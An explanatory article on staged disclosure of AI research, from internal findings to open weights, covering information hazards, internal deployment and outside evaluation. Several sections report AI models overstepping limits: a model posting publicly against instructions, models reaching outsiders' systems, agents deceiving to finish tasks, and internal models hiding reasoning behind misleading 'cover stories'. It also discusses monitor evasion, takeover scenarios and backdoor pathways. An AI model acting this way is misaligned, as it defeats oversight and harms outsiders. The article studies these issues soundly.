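# Staged disclosure of AI research results: from internal finding to announcement, paper, code and released model

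## What are the stages of disclosure, and what does each one hand over?

Staged disclosure is the release of a research result in steps, each of which gives outsiders something new. In artificial intelligence, the result is usually a new model or a new way of building one, and it is usually held by a company. The company can keep quiet, announce the finding, publish the method, publish the code and data, let selected people use the finished model, or let anyone download and keep the model.

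Deciding what to disclose is hard because a disclosure rarely reaches only the people it should help. A paper that lets a university group check a safety claim may also let a competitor skip months of experiments. Much of the argument about disclosure is over how much each stage speeds up capability diffusion, the spread of the ability to build or use an AI capability from its first developer to others.

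### What there is to disclose

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers. To set them, the developer runs a program, the training code, over an enormous body of text and other data. The program has the model make predictions, measures the error, changes every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Running the finished model costs far less. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run it or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples.

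The weights do not include a description of how the developer produced them. To learn that, another team needs the method details: the architecture (how the parts of the model fit together), the training procedure and the settings.

Most users have hosted access to a model and never handle its weights. The model stays on the developer's computers, and users send it requests over the internet, either in a chat application or through an API, which lets other programs use the model. The developer can see each request and refuse it. The governance researcher Toby Shevlane named this arrangement structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it as allowing the developer to enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access.

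Hosted access still lets outsiders copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Companies distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but competitors can distill those models too. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three rival laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

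### The six stages

| Stage | What the developer does | What an outsider then holds |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Keeps the result, and perhaps uses it in its own work (internal deployment) | Nothing, barring leaks and theft |
| Announced | States that the result exists and how good it is | The knowledge that something works |
| Method published | Describes the method details in a paper | The recipe |
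| Code and data published | Releases the training programs and the data | The tools and ingredients |
| Limited access | Lets selected users send requests to a hosted model | The use of the model, on the developer's terms |
| Open weights | Lets anyone download the weights | The model itself |

Ordinary commercial sale is a wider version of limited access. The host keeps the same controls but drops most of the vetting.

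The usual reference for grades between secret and open is Solaiman (2023), *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, which has six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged (as with OpenAI's language model GPT-2 in 2019), hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Towards the open end, outside audits and research get easier and misuse gets harder to control. The gradient measures access to a finished system, so a model that nobody outside has heard of and a model known only from a press release both count as fully closed. For a new training method, the difference between those two can matter a good deal, so the table has separate stages for silence and announcement. Solaiman deals with papers and code separately, sorting what a developer might release into three groups: access to the model, components that help outsiders analyse its risks (evaluation results, documentation, training data) and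 components that help them replicate it (a technical paper, training code, configuration settings).

### One finding at every stage

Suppose a laboratory invents a training method that halves the compute, or computer processing, needed to reach a given level of ability. A training run that used to cost $300 million now costs $150 million. The laboratory uses the method to train a new model.

While the finding stays internal, a rival gains nothing and does not know that it has fallen behind. An attacker would have to steal something. Outside safety researchers keep forecasting AI progress from cost figures that are off by a factor of two. A regulator may learn slightly more, because SB 53, a 2025 California law, covers models that only a company's own employees use (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Large developers must send a state agency summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal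 use, by default every three months (Mayer Brown, 2025). Because those summaries concern catastrophic risk, they need not mention a cheaper way of training.

Now the laboratory announces that it has halved its costs but gives no details. The rival learns that it is possible to find such savings and can assign staff to look for them. Safety researchers can update their forecasts, but they can't verify the claimed reduction. The regulator can ask the laboratory about it, while the news is of almost no use to a criminal group.

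Publishing the method changes the rival's position most, because any laboratory with its own data centres can now train all its future models at half the price. A real counterpart is Muon, an optimiser, which is the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the weights. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Muon is about twice as compute-efficient as AdamW, the default for nearly a decade, and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and DeepSeek have both adopted it for large models. An announcement could have conveyed this in a sentence, but a published method is much more specific. *Muon* (2025) lists the number of rounds in the matrix calculation at the core of the optimiser (five), its three coefficients (3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315) and a scaling factor that lets a team reuse its old AdamW settings directly.

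Publication also let outsiders test the claimed saving in compute. The experiments in *Muon* reached any given level of error with 48–52% of the compute that AdamW required. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reported needing 10–15% fewer tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads in training) for the same error. For a model of fixed size, compute rises roughly in proportion to tokens, so this is a much smaller saving. The two set-ups differ, so both results may hold. Nobody else could have found the discrepancy if the inventors had only announced that they had halved the compute.

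The criminal group still gains little from the invented paper, because a $300 million training run would cost $150 million even with the new method. A government with its own AI programme counts as a rival here. A safety researcher can repeat the method on a small model and see whether it changes behaviour as well as cost. The regulator learns that a rule that applies above a fixed amount of training compute will now miss some models it would have covered before.

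With the code and data, teams can use a method without rebuilding it from its description, including teams that could not have rebuilt it. Safety researchers can trace an odd behaviour to the training examples that may have caused it. Attackers with modest budgets can also start to train small models for their own purposes, which is why Solaiman rates the components needed for replication as high-risk.

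Limited access reverses this pattern. The rival, if it can get an account, may distil some of the new model's abilities, but it cannot learn from the model's answers how the laboratory halved its costs. An attacker who gets past the vetting can use a capable assistant, but only under observation. Safety researchers can test what the model does but mostly cannot study why, since some interpretability work (the study of a model's internal workings) needs the weights, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The regulator can deal with a company that is able to switch the model off. Under SB 53 it also has a public transparency report on the model's risks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, under which developers report directly to regulators. Direct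 reporting means that a regulator can learn of a result that has not been made public.

Attackers gain more from open weights than from all the other stages together. They can remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and the developer cannot see what happens on someone else's machine. Tse and colleagues add, however, that the largest models take so much hardware and skill to run and modify that the risk at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Safety researchers also gain a lot. By the definition in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), an open-weight release lets them compute the model's full probability distribution over possible outputs, whereas a hosted service may return only the text. The regulator can run its own tests but cannot order anyone to withdraw the model. The rival gets one free model but not the method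 for making it, because, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can reproduce the training from the weights alone.

Later stages of disclosure do not always give everyone more. A short paper may be more useful to a rival than the model's weights, while an attacker may get more from the weights.

### Ideas, data and attention

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of the many types it lists fit the stages of disclosure fairly well.

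An idea hazard is a risk created by a general idea, even without detailed specifications. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to build a bomb, which may be all a well-prepared developer needs. Sometimes demonstrating that something is possible is enough to help. Announcements carry this kind of hazard. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Published code and data fall into this category, as do open weights, which consist entirely of specifics. A method paper carries both kinds of hazard, with the idea in its abstract and the data in its table of settings.

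Attention hazards are harder to assign to a stage because they arise when someone draws attention to a potent idea or piece of data that is already public. Suppose the laboratory says that its saving came from an old technique in the open literature. Its rivals now know where to look, even though it has revealed nothing about the technique itself. Limited access can have the same effect, since a developer that reserves a model for vetted security teams reveals what the model is good at. Secrecy doesn't reliably prevent this either. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable.

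Bostrom explicitly declines to estimate how common or serious these harms are, or to weigh them against the benefits of information. A laboratory can therefore use his typology to classify a disclosure, but not to decide whether to make it.

### Comparing the stages

We can compare the stages by who can use what the developer discloses, how much time it saves them, and whether anyone can take it back.

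The word "open" is misleading about whether people can use a model. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish between a component being available and being accessible, meaning that people can in practice do something with it. They divide accessibility into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, tools and the skill required) and utility (for instance, whether the model works in the user's language). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was free to download, but by their estimate running it locally took at least eight specialised processors, which cost at least $200,000, excluding servers. The weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro take up 865 gigabytes, as Willison (2026) noted in *DeepSeek V4* on the day of release. Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, draws the same distinction in a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*,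 by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), arguing that an open licence does not put a system within reach of the people who need it most.

A closed model with a good chat window may reach more people than an open model that needs a server room, because people with no technical skill, including malicious ones, can use it. Hardware barriers are also not permanent. Users can rent processors, and Solaiman and colleagues mention a distilled version of a DeepSeek model small enough for a personal computer.

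A paper saves a rival the search for the result, code saves it from having to rebuild the method, and weights save a user the whole training run. The time saved depends on what the recipient already has, so a rival that was a month away from the same discovery saves a month at most. A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what is already possible. This risk is smaller when there are better alternative routes to a comparable capability, such as a competitor's model, theft or independent invention.

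*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats release as irreversible once the weights can be downloaded, and most writers on release agree. Tse and colleagues call open-weight release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Bengio and colleagues observe that hosting sites can delete their copies, which hinders casual users, but a determined person will find a copy elsewhere.

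That line is right for models, but for knowledge it falls much earlier, at the announcement, because a rival can't be made to forget that a method works. Hosted access is also only partly reversible, since the developer can close a distiller's account but can't take back the answers it has already given out.

### The order varies

Some results move through the stages in the table from top to bottom, but many do not. On 24 April 2026, DeepSeek released a technical report, open weights and API access for its V4 models together. The report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), covers the architecture and the training framework, including an efficient implementation of Muon. In August, DeepSeek released its next Pro model through the API first and the weights afterwards, as Willison (2026) recorded in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*.

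Other developers sell access for years and never publish a method. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of the major companies, found them most opaque about training data, training compute and what happens to their models after release. Open-weight developers skip steps too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the full data recipe, although a public consortium in Switzerland released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

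Developers do not always control when a model's weights become public. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and release the weights later. Solaiman records that the weights leaked after 12 days.

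## What are the risks and benefits of keeping a result inside the lab?

A company that holds back a new model usually keeps using it internally. Its programmers and researchers may work with the model for months before anyone else can, partly to build the next one. The developer therefore benefits a good deal before release, and some of the dangers people associate with release can also arise during this period.

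### Unreleased models at work

Anthropic's risk documents describe internal deployment in some detail. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its staff were heavily using Claude Mythos Preview for coding, data generation and other agentic work (multi-step tasks that a model carries out largely by itself). At the time, the only outsiders with access were selected customers in a research preview. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered a newer model, labelled "Model 2". Staff were already using it "heavily", and Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, quoted the company as saying, "We do not currently have plans to release this model externally." According to SiliconANGLE, researchers used Model 2 to write software, generate training data for AI models and automate other engineering tasks.

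Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions of models that it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests that Model 2 might also have been withheld because it was highly specialised for internal tasks, too dangerous to release, or too helpful to competitors. Outsiders have no good way to choose between these explanations.

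How far ahead Model 2 was depends on the measure. Anthropic called it a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, though a smaller one than the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz points out that it led by only 1.5 points on an index of general capability, about a month of progress at the usual rate. But Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how far a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. So the internal-public gap (the difference between a developer's best internal model and the best model the public can use) may look small on a general index but be larger for the work of building AI. Anthropic was also less sure of its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements.

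This use has already changed how Anthropic does research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) relays the August report's claims that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's production systems and that AI assistance had made internal AI research significantly faster, though Anthropic did not believe it was yet twice as fast.

The public sometimes gets the results of a model that hasn't been released. Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026) reports in *AI employees sound alarm* that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems.

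### The case for holding back

The simplest argument for keeping a model inside the lab is that criminals can't use a model they can't access. This matters most for the first model that can give serious help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon, because no substitute exists yet.

Withholding a result also denies help to rivals, who could distil a released model or use it to automate parts of their own research. Anthropic evidently takes the risk of helping competitors seriously even when only information is at stake, since it gave that risk as its reason for censoring an outside assessment of its research (discussed below).

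A delay also gives the developer time to find out what the model does and to build safeguards, though this helps only if the safeguards can be built. In November 2026 Mills reported, from more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The sources said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Staff were also debating a compromise in which the companies would keep future frontier models internal permanently and offer outsiders products built with them, in areas such as science, mathematics and business software.

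OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson disputed the premise of the middle course, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and longest phase of training) for a recent model to allow more security work, the spokesperson said.

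Mills's sources are anonymous and the article provides no test results to examine, so it is better evidence about opinion inside the two companies than about the models. Still, two dozen sources is a lot for this kind of story, and neither company's statement denied that the stronger models exist.

### A training method that got out

A developer that holds a result back also assumes that it controls what leaves the lab. In 2026, OpenAI found that this assumption did not fully hold for a general-purpose model designed to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI had already announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős, but only a limited group inside the company could use the model, under monitoring.

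OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that staff set to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement by devising a new schedule, which it named PowerCool, for lowering the learning rate. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step, and developers normally lower it towards the end of training. The model was instructed to report the result only on Slack, the company's internal messaging system. But the contest's instructions are to post results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the model followed those, getting past the restrictions that should have stopped it.

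OpenAI closed the posting quickly, but several contestants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. Every later record, from 3,030 training steps down to 2,890, cites the posting. One of those entries came from Prime Intellect, a company that was testing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on the same contest. Opus had read the posting, adopted the idea and credited it. The training method passed from an unreleased OpenAI model to an Anthropic model without anyone at OpenAI deciding to publish it.

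PowerCool is a modest trick for small models, so OpenAI probably lost little from its disclosure. It is still an awkward case, because the method can't be made secret again and the same could presumably happen with a more valuable one.

After this and other incidents, including an attempt by the model to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs. It also built a monitor that can pause the session and alert the user. The monitor examines whole sequences of actions, because each step can look harmless on its own. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged all the misses low-severity. It then restored limited internal access, and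 several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

OpenAI concludes that tests before deployment must be combined with limited, monitored use, because the tests had missed these behaviours. That seems right, though the evidence is a small replay and the company's own account. It also means that models can do harm before release. Mills attributes the break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 to unreleased models, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models under evaluation gained access to outsiders' real systems after a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet.

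### The internal-public gap argument

If harm can start inside the lab, a policy that only delays release may act too late to prevent it. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), a post on a blog of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues this at some length. It tentatively advises developers not to delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal deployment.

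The post is mainly about two dangers. One is a takeover by a misaligned AI, meaning an AI with goals that its developers did not intend. The other is a takeover by an AI that serves a single person or a small group. For both, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A company deploys a model internally. Staff can use it, and it can do AI research by itself, but the public cannot get it.
2. The model helps to build a more capable successor. Once it does most of the research, its goals largely determine the successor's goals.
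3. The company releases the successor. If that model is able and inclined to take over, it now does so. If not, the company uses it internally and the cycle starts again.
4. A safety check just before release therefore comes late. The decisive event was the handing over of research to the earlier model.
5. Delay has costs in the meantime. Work inside the company continues while everyone else has older models, so the internal-public gap grows.

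The author's example is the story *AI 2027*, in which a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. A descendant of Agent-5 doesn't kill off humanity until 2030, but by then a decision about deployment would come years too late.

The post gives several reasons why the company couldn't simply refuse to release a dangerous successor. A model capable of taking over may also be able to appear safe, or to win the political struggle over its release. Competition between companies or countries would create pressure to release such a useful model. Even if the company withheld the model, it might escape, or someone might steal its weights and deploy them.

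On this account, the growing gap between internal and public models is harmful in itself because it gives society less time to understand what is coming and concentrates power. Outside safety researchers have to study weaker models than the ones that matter. People also cannot use stronger AI for things like forming accurate beliefs and coordinating. Giving selected outsiders access to a model could provide some of these benefits, but the author guesses that it would not provide most of them.

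To illustrate the fifth step, suppose a company always releases a model four months after starting to use it internally. If progress is steady, the public is four months of progress behind. But if the internal model doubles the speed of research, the same four-month delay leaves the public eight months of progress behind, measured at the old pace.

Anthropic's own analysis partly supports the claim that the danger lies in internal use. The post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) sets out the eight pathways to catastrophe in the August report. In two of them, a model could affect its successors, either by planting backdoors in code to help future misaligned models or by poisoning their training data. In the risk report, Anthropic also judges catastrophic harm from external use to be unlikely compared with harm from internal use. According to the post, this is because outsiders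 probably use the models less and more conservatively. But Anthropic rates the overall risk as low, so it agrees with the AI Futures post more about where the danger lies than about how large it is.

The second step seems the most open to doubt. An internal model has some influence on its successor, but "determine" is too strong a word while people still direct most of the research and choose what goes into training. Anthropic estimated that its research was not yet going twice as fast, which suggests that in mid-2026 the company was still well short of the situation the argument describes. If so, the argument is a warning about the next few models.

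The author therefore concludes that the best policy for models that can automate AI research, or nearly can, would be to release them publicly *before* using them for research inside the company. Developers now use new models internally first. Internal use might help the company judge whether a model is misaligned. The author gives this some weight, but would rather a new model start on lower-stakes work than AI research.

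### Objections to the argument

The most obvious objection is misuse, and the author thinks the effect of delay on it depends on the period. In the short term, delay probably reduces misuse of the first models with a real chance of enabling a catastrophe. Over the following one to five years the effect is unclear, because gradual release shows people what the risks are and lets many more defenders prepare. In the longer term the author thinks delay is likely to be bad, especially if future AI invents the worst weapons, because the outcome would then depend on how well society had handled the whole transition.

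Defence is probably harder against a pathogen than against malware, but a developer can train a released model to refuse dangerous biology requests without hindering defenders much. Refusals would hinder defenders more in cybersecurity, where they ask for many of the same things as attackers.

The author also considers a consistent policy of secrecy, in which a company never advances the public frontier and gives defenders the largest possible lead. This might be the best protection against misuse in the near or medium term, but it would be expensive and take a lot of discipline. If someone later released a much stronger model, society would face the whole jump in capability at once.

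This view rests on a judgement, made in about June 2026, that models at the level of Mythos carried little risk of global catastrophe. Anthropic had by then held Mythos back from the public for four months, and the author therefore thought the company should have released it soon after training. Anyone who rates the misuse risk higher will reasonably disagree.

The author thinks the biggest downside of releasing a model is plausibly that it speeds up AI research elsewhere. Competitors can use the model for their own research or distil it, which brings dangerous AI closer and narrows the leading developer's lead. The author guesses that the benefits of release outweigh this, and adds that a developer could block the use of its models for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do.

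In the post's argument, internal deployment is dangerous because the model is so good at AI research, but such a model would also greatly help every competitor who could get access to it. The post doesn't resolve this conflict. Both the argument and the objection grow stronger as the model gets better at research, and neither side has numbers to support its case. Whether to release the model then depends on how well blocking research requests works in practice and how much one values the leader's head start. That value depends on whether one expects the leader to use a long lead for safety work or fears what else the leader might do with it.

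The last objection is that delaying release may be a first step towards slowing everything down. The post calls this very possible, and asks people who support delay for that reason to say so openly. There is some evidence that delayed release and slower development go together. OpenAI paused internal access to its long-running model, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing reinforcement learning, a phase of training in which models learn by trial and error, to improve safety. But Axios reported in August that Anthropic was holding back Model 2 without slowing development broadly, the combination the post warns against.

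The argument is a good reason not to count a delayed release as a safety measure when the company is using the model heavily in-house. It is a weaker reason to release any particular model, since the company could close the gap just as well by slowing its internal work. The author also suspects that rules that apply at release, such as the public transparency report under California's SB 53, may widen the gap.

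### What outsiders can find out

Judging these risks and benefits requires information about models that outsiders cannot use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the most ambitious attempt so far to gather that information. METR is an independent organisation that tests AI models and reviews developers' claims about risk. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

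METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals. It assessed companies as they stood between 16 February and 16 March, regardless of what they had released. An assessment tied to product launches would miss a model like Model 2.

METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity.

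- **Means.** Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, at stealth and at anticipating an adversary, as METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises.
- **Motive.** On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits in order to finish or to seem to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent taking egregious action to gain long-term power.
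- **Opportunity.** The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. A METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving AI, disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Had the monitors also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change considerably within months.

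Part of the reassurance is already outdated. METR thought monitoring would probably work because the best models needed to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. But by November, Mills's sources described internal models that hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the monitors.

The terms of the exercise also limit it. Any company could have left at any point without METR saying so, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Companies could redact or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned this only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It discloses all this and explains that its work depends on good relations with the companies. But none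 of them had the right to approve the final report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements.

In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. METR reviewed the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with "low" as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They found the report's case far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

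Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, which includes material left out of the public version. Some of the withheld examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have been too reassured, at least on this point. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither.

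METR soon got much closer access. According to Akinai Kanehiro's (2026) report in the Japanese press, Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same use of internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic also said it would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

Anthropic kept the right to redact, however, and used it in November on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say that evidence had been removed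 and describe it in general terms, though for some of the redactions even a clear description would have revealed too much.

In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. In its earlier review of the February report, METR had raised a related concern that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated.

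Readers have to take most of this on trust. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent person might have read it differently. This is the main concern of Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can interpret it themselves and need to trust only that the evaluators are not lying. Publishing evidence also shows which evaluators are good, and it is the main way for companies to learn from each other's safety work, because sharing detailed information privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult.

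Cotra accepts that some redaction to protect companies' intellectual property is unavoidable. Research acceleration is a particularly hard case, because the details an outsider would need to judge how much Claude speeds up Anthropic's work are probably the same ones a rival would need to get the same speed-up.

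## What does an announcement give away when the method stays secret?

Anthropic let METR publish its conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence behind them, treating the conclusions as safer to release. They are clearly safer when the concern is that a rival will copy a technique. But a result is also valuable without its method, especially to a rival that did not know the result was possible.

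### Why it helps to know that something works

Suppose a company is considering a research programme that would cost $50 million and be worth $300 million if it succeeded. On average, the programme pays if its chance of success is above one in six (50 divided by 300). The company's researchers put the chance at 10%, which makes the expected return $30 million, so the managers turn the proposal down. Then another laboratory announces that it has achieved the same result. The company still lacks the method and may still fail, but its researchers now put the chance at 60%. This raises the expected return to $180 million, and the managers fund the programme.

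A programme that costs C and would be worth V is worth trying when the probability of success is higher than C/V. An announcement raises that probability. It can also raise V if the result is better than anyone expected, or lower V if being second is worth much less than being first. An announcement also affects teams that have already started. After six months of failure, a team might conclude that the idea is no good, but if it knows that someone else succeeded, it will look for its own mistake.

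This effect varies a lot between recipients. A company that already put the chance at 40% was going to do the work anyway, so the news saves it little. A company without the $50 million gains nothing it can use, and a recipient that doesn't believe the announcement doesn't gain much either.

The atomic bomb is the usual precedent. Two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, Stalin put the Soviet bomb project, until then fairly small, under a special committee with sweeping powers, headed by the security chief Lavrentiy Beria. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The timing fits the idea that a demonstration leads others to commit more resources, but the case is a poor test of a demonstration's effect by itself, because Soviet spies had already supplied detailed information about the American design, and the US government published the Smyth Report,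 an official technical history of its project, within a week of Hiroshima.

### GPT-3 and the companies that could have built it

AI has a better-documented case in GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020. The language model had 175 billion weights, far more than its predecessors. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), the researcher Ben Cottier traced how other organisations came to have similar models. He studied nine models, including GPT-3, and recorded when each developer finished its model, what the computing cost and how many people worked on it. He distinguished four ways a developer could get such a model: using one that someone else has published, replicating it, making a small change to an existing method, or having the same idea independently.

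Computing power was the main obstacle for most developers, followed by expertise. Google and DeepMind (then separate labs with the same parent company) had plenty of both and could easily have assembled the training data. According to Rethink Priorities, they seemed to lack insight into how useful a model like GPT-3 would be and how predictably language models improve as they grow. In terms of the example above, they had the $50 million but underestimated the chance of success or the value.

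DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that colleagues had begun scaling up language models before the paper, soon after he arrived in October 2019, but that GPT-3 added "an organizational push". Cottier's best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up the work at both companies by six months, with a 90% confidence interval of one to 18 months.

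He ranked publicity about what GPT-3 could do first among the things that sped up the development of similar models, ahead of donated computing power and open-source training tools. Excitement grew after the paper came out, when people with access to the hosted model began posting demonstrations on Twitter. Seeing the model at work apparently persuaded people more than reading the scores.

The study is limited as evidence about announcements because OpenAI published a full paper on GPT-3, including much of the method, and Cottier could not separate the paper's effect from that of the publicity or of inside knowledge passing between laboratories. The six-month estimate is one careful person's judgement, and the interval is wide enough to include a negligible effect. Still, the finding about Google and DeepMind doesn't depend on the exact number. Both were among the best-equipped laboratories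 in the world and had nearly everything they needed, but they were slow because they had not seen that the result was worth the money.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI's o1 was closer to a pure announcement. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, as a hosted service. The company said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, and that results improved with both more of this training and more time to think. It did not publish the details needed to reproduce the training, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

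On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. One way to measure the gap between closed and open-weight models is to count the months from when the first closed model passes a given score on a test to when the first open-weight model does. On several tests, o1-preview was the first closed model to pass the score and R1 was the first open-weight one, 4.3 months later.

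It is tempting to say that the announcement started the clock, but there are other explanations.

The ideas were partly public. Researchers had been writing about step-by-step reasoning in language models since 2022, and in February 2024 DeepSeek published the reinforcement-learning algorithm that it later used for R1. The press had also reported on an OpenAI reasoning project called Q* as early as November 2023. So months before o1 appeared, DeepSeek had much of the method it needed and a reason to suspect that OpenAI had found a promising approach.

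DeepSeek may also have trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of this. DeepSeek later denied doing it deliberately for R1, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model included text written by OpenAI's models. Copying can't easily explain the whole result, because OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning. DeepSeek also trained a version called R1-Zero by rewarding correct answers, without worked examples of reasoning, although it started from the same base model.

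Independent work is the hardest explanation to assess. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, presented its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1. Perhaps several groups would have reached the idea in early 2025 even without the September announcement, but it is equally possible that both companies read the announcement and reacted in the same way.

The most likely explanation combines these. DeepSeek had a strong base model and a suitable algorithm, and it learned from o1 that putting a great deal of computing power into that combination would be worthwhile. DeepSeek took 4.3 months to follow, but we can't tell how much time the announcement saved because nobody knows when DeepSeek would have built R1 without it.

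On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, which is gold-medal standard. It published the model's proofs but said it would release nothing with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later (Willison 2026). Two days is too short to build such a model, so Google's result clearly didn't depend on OpenAI's announcement. On 27 November, about 4.3 months after that announcement, DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, an open-weight model that reached gold-medal scores on the same problems.

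### OpenAI's mathematics results

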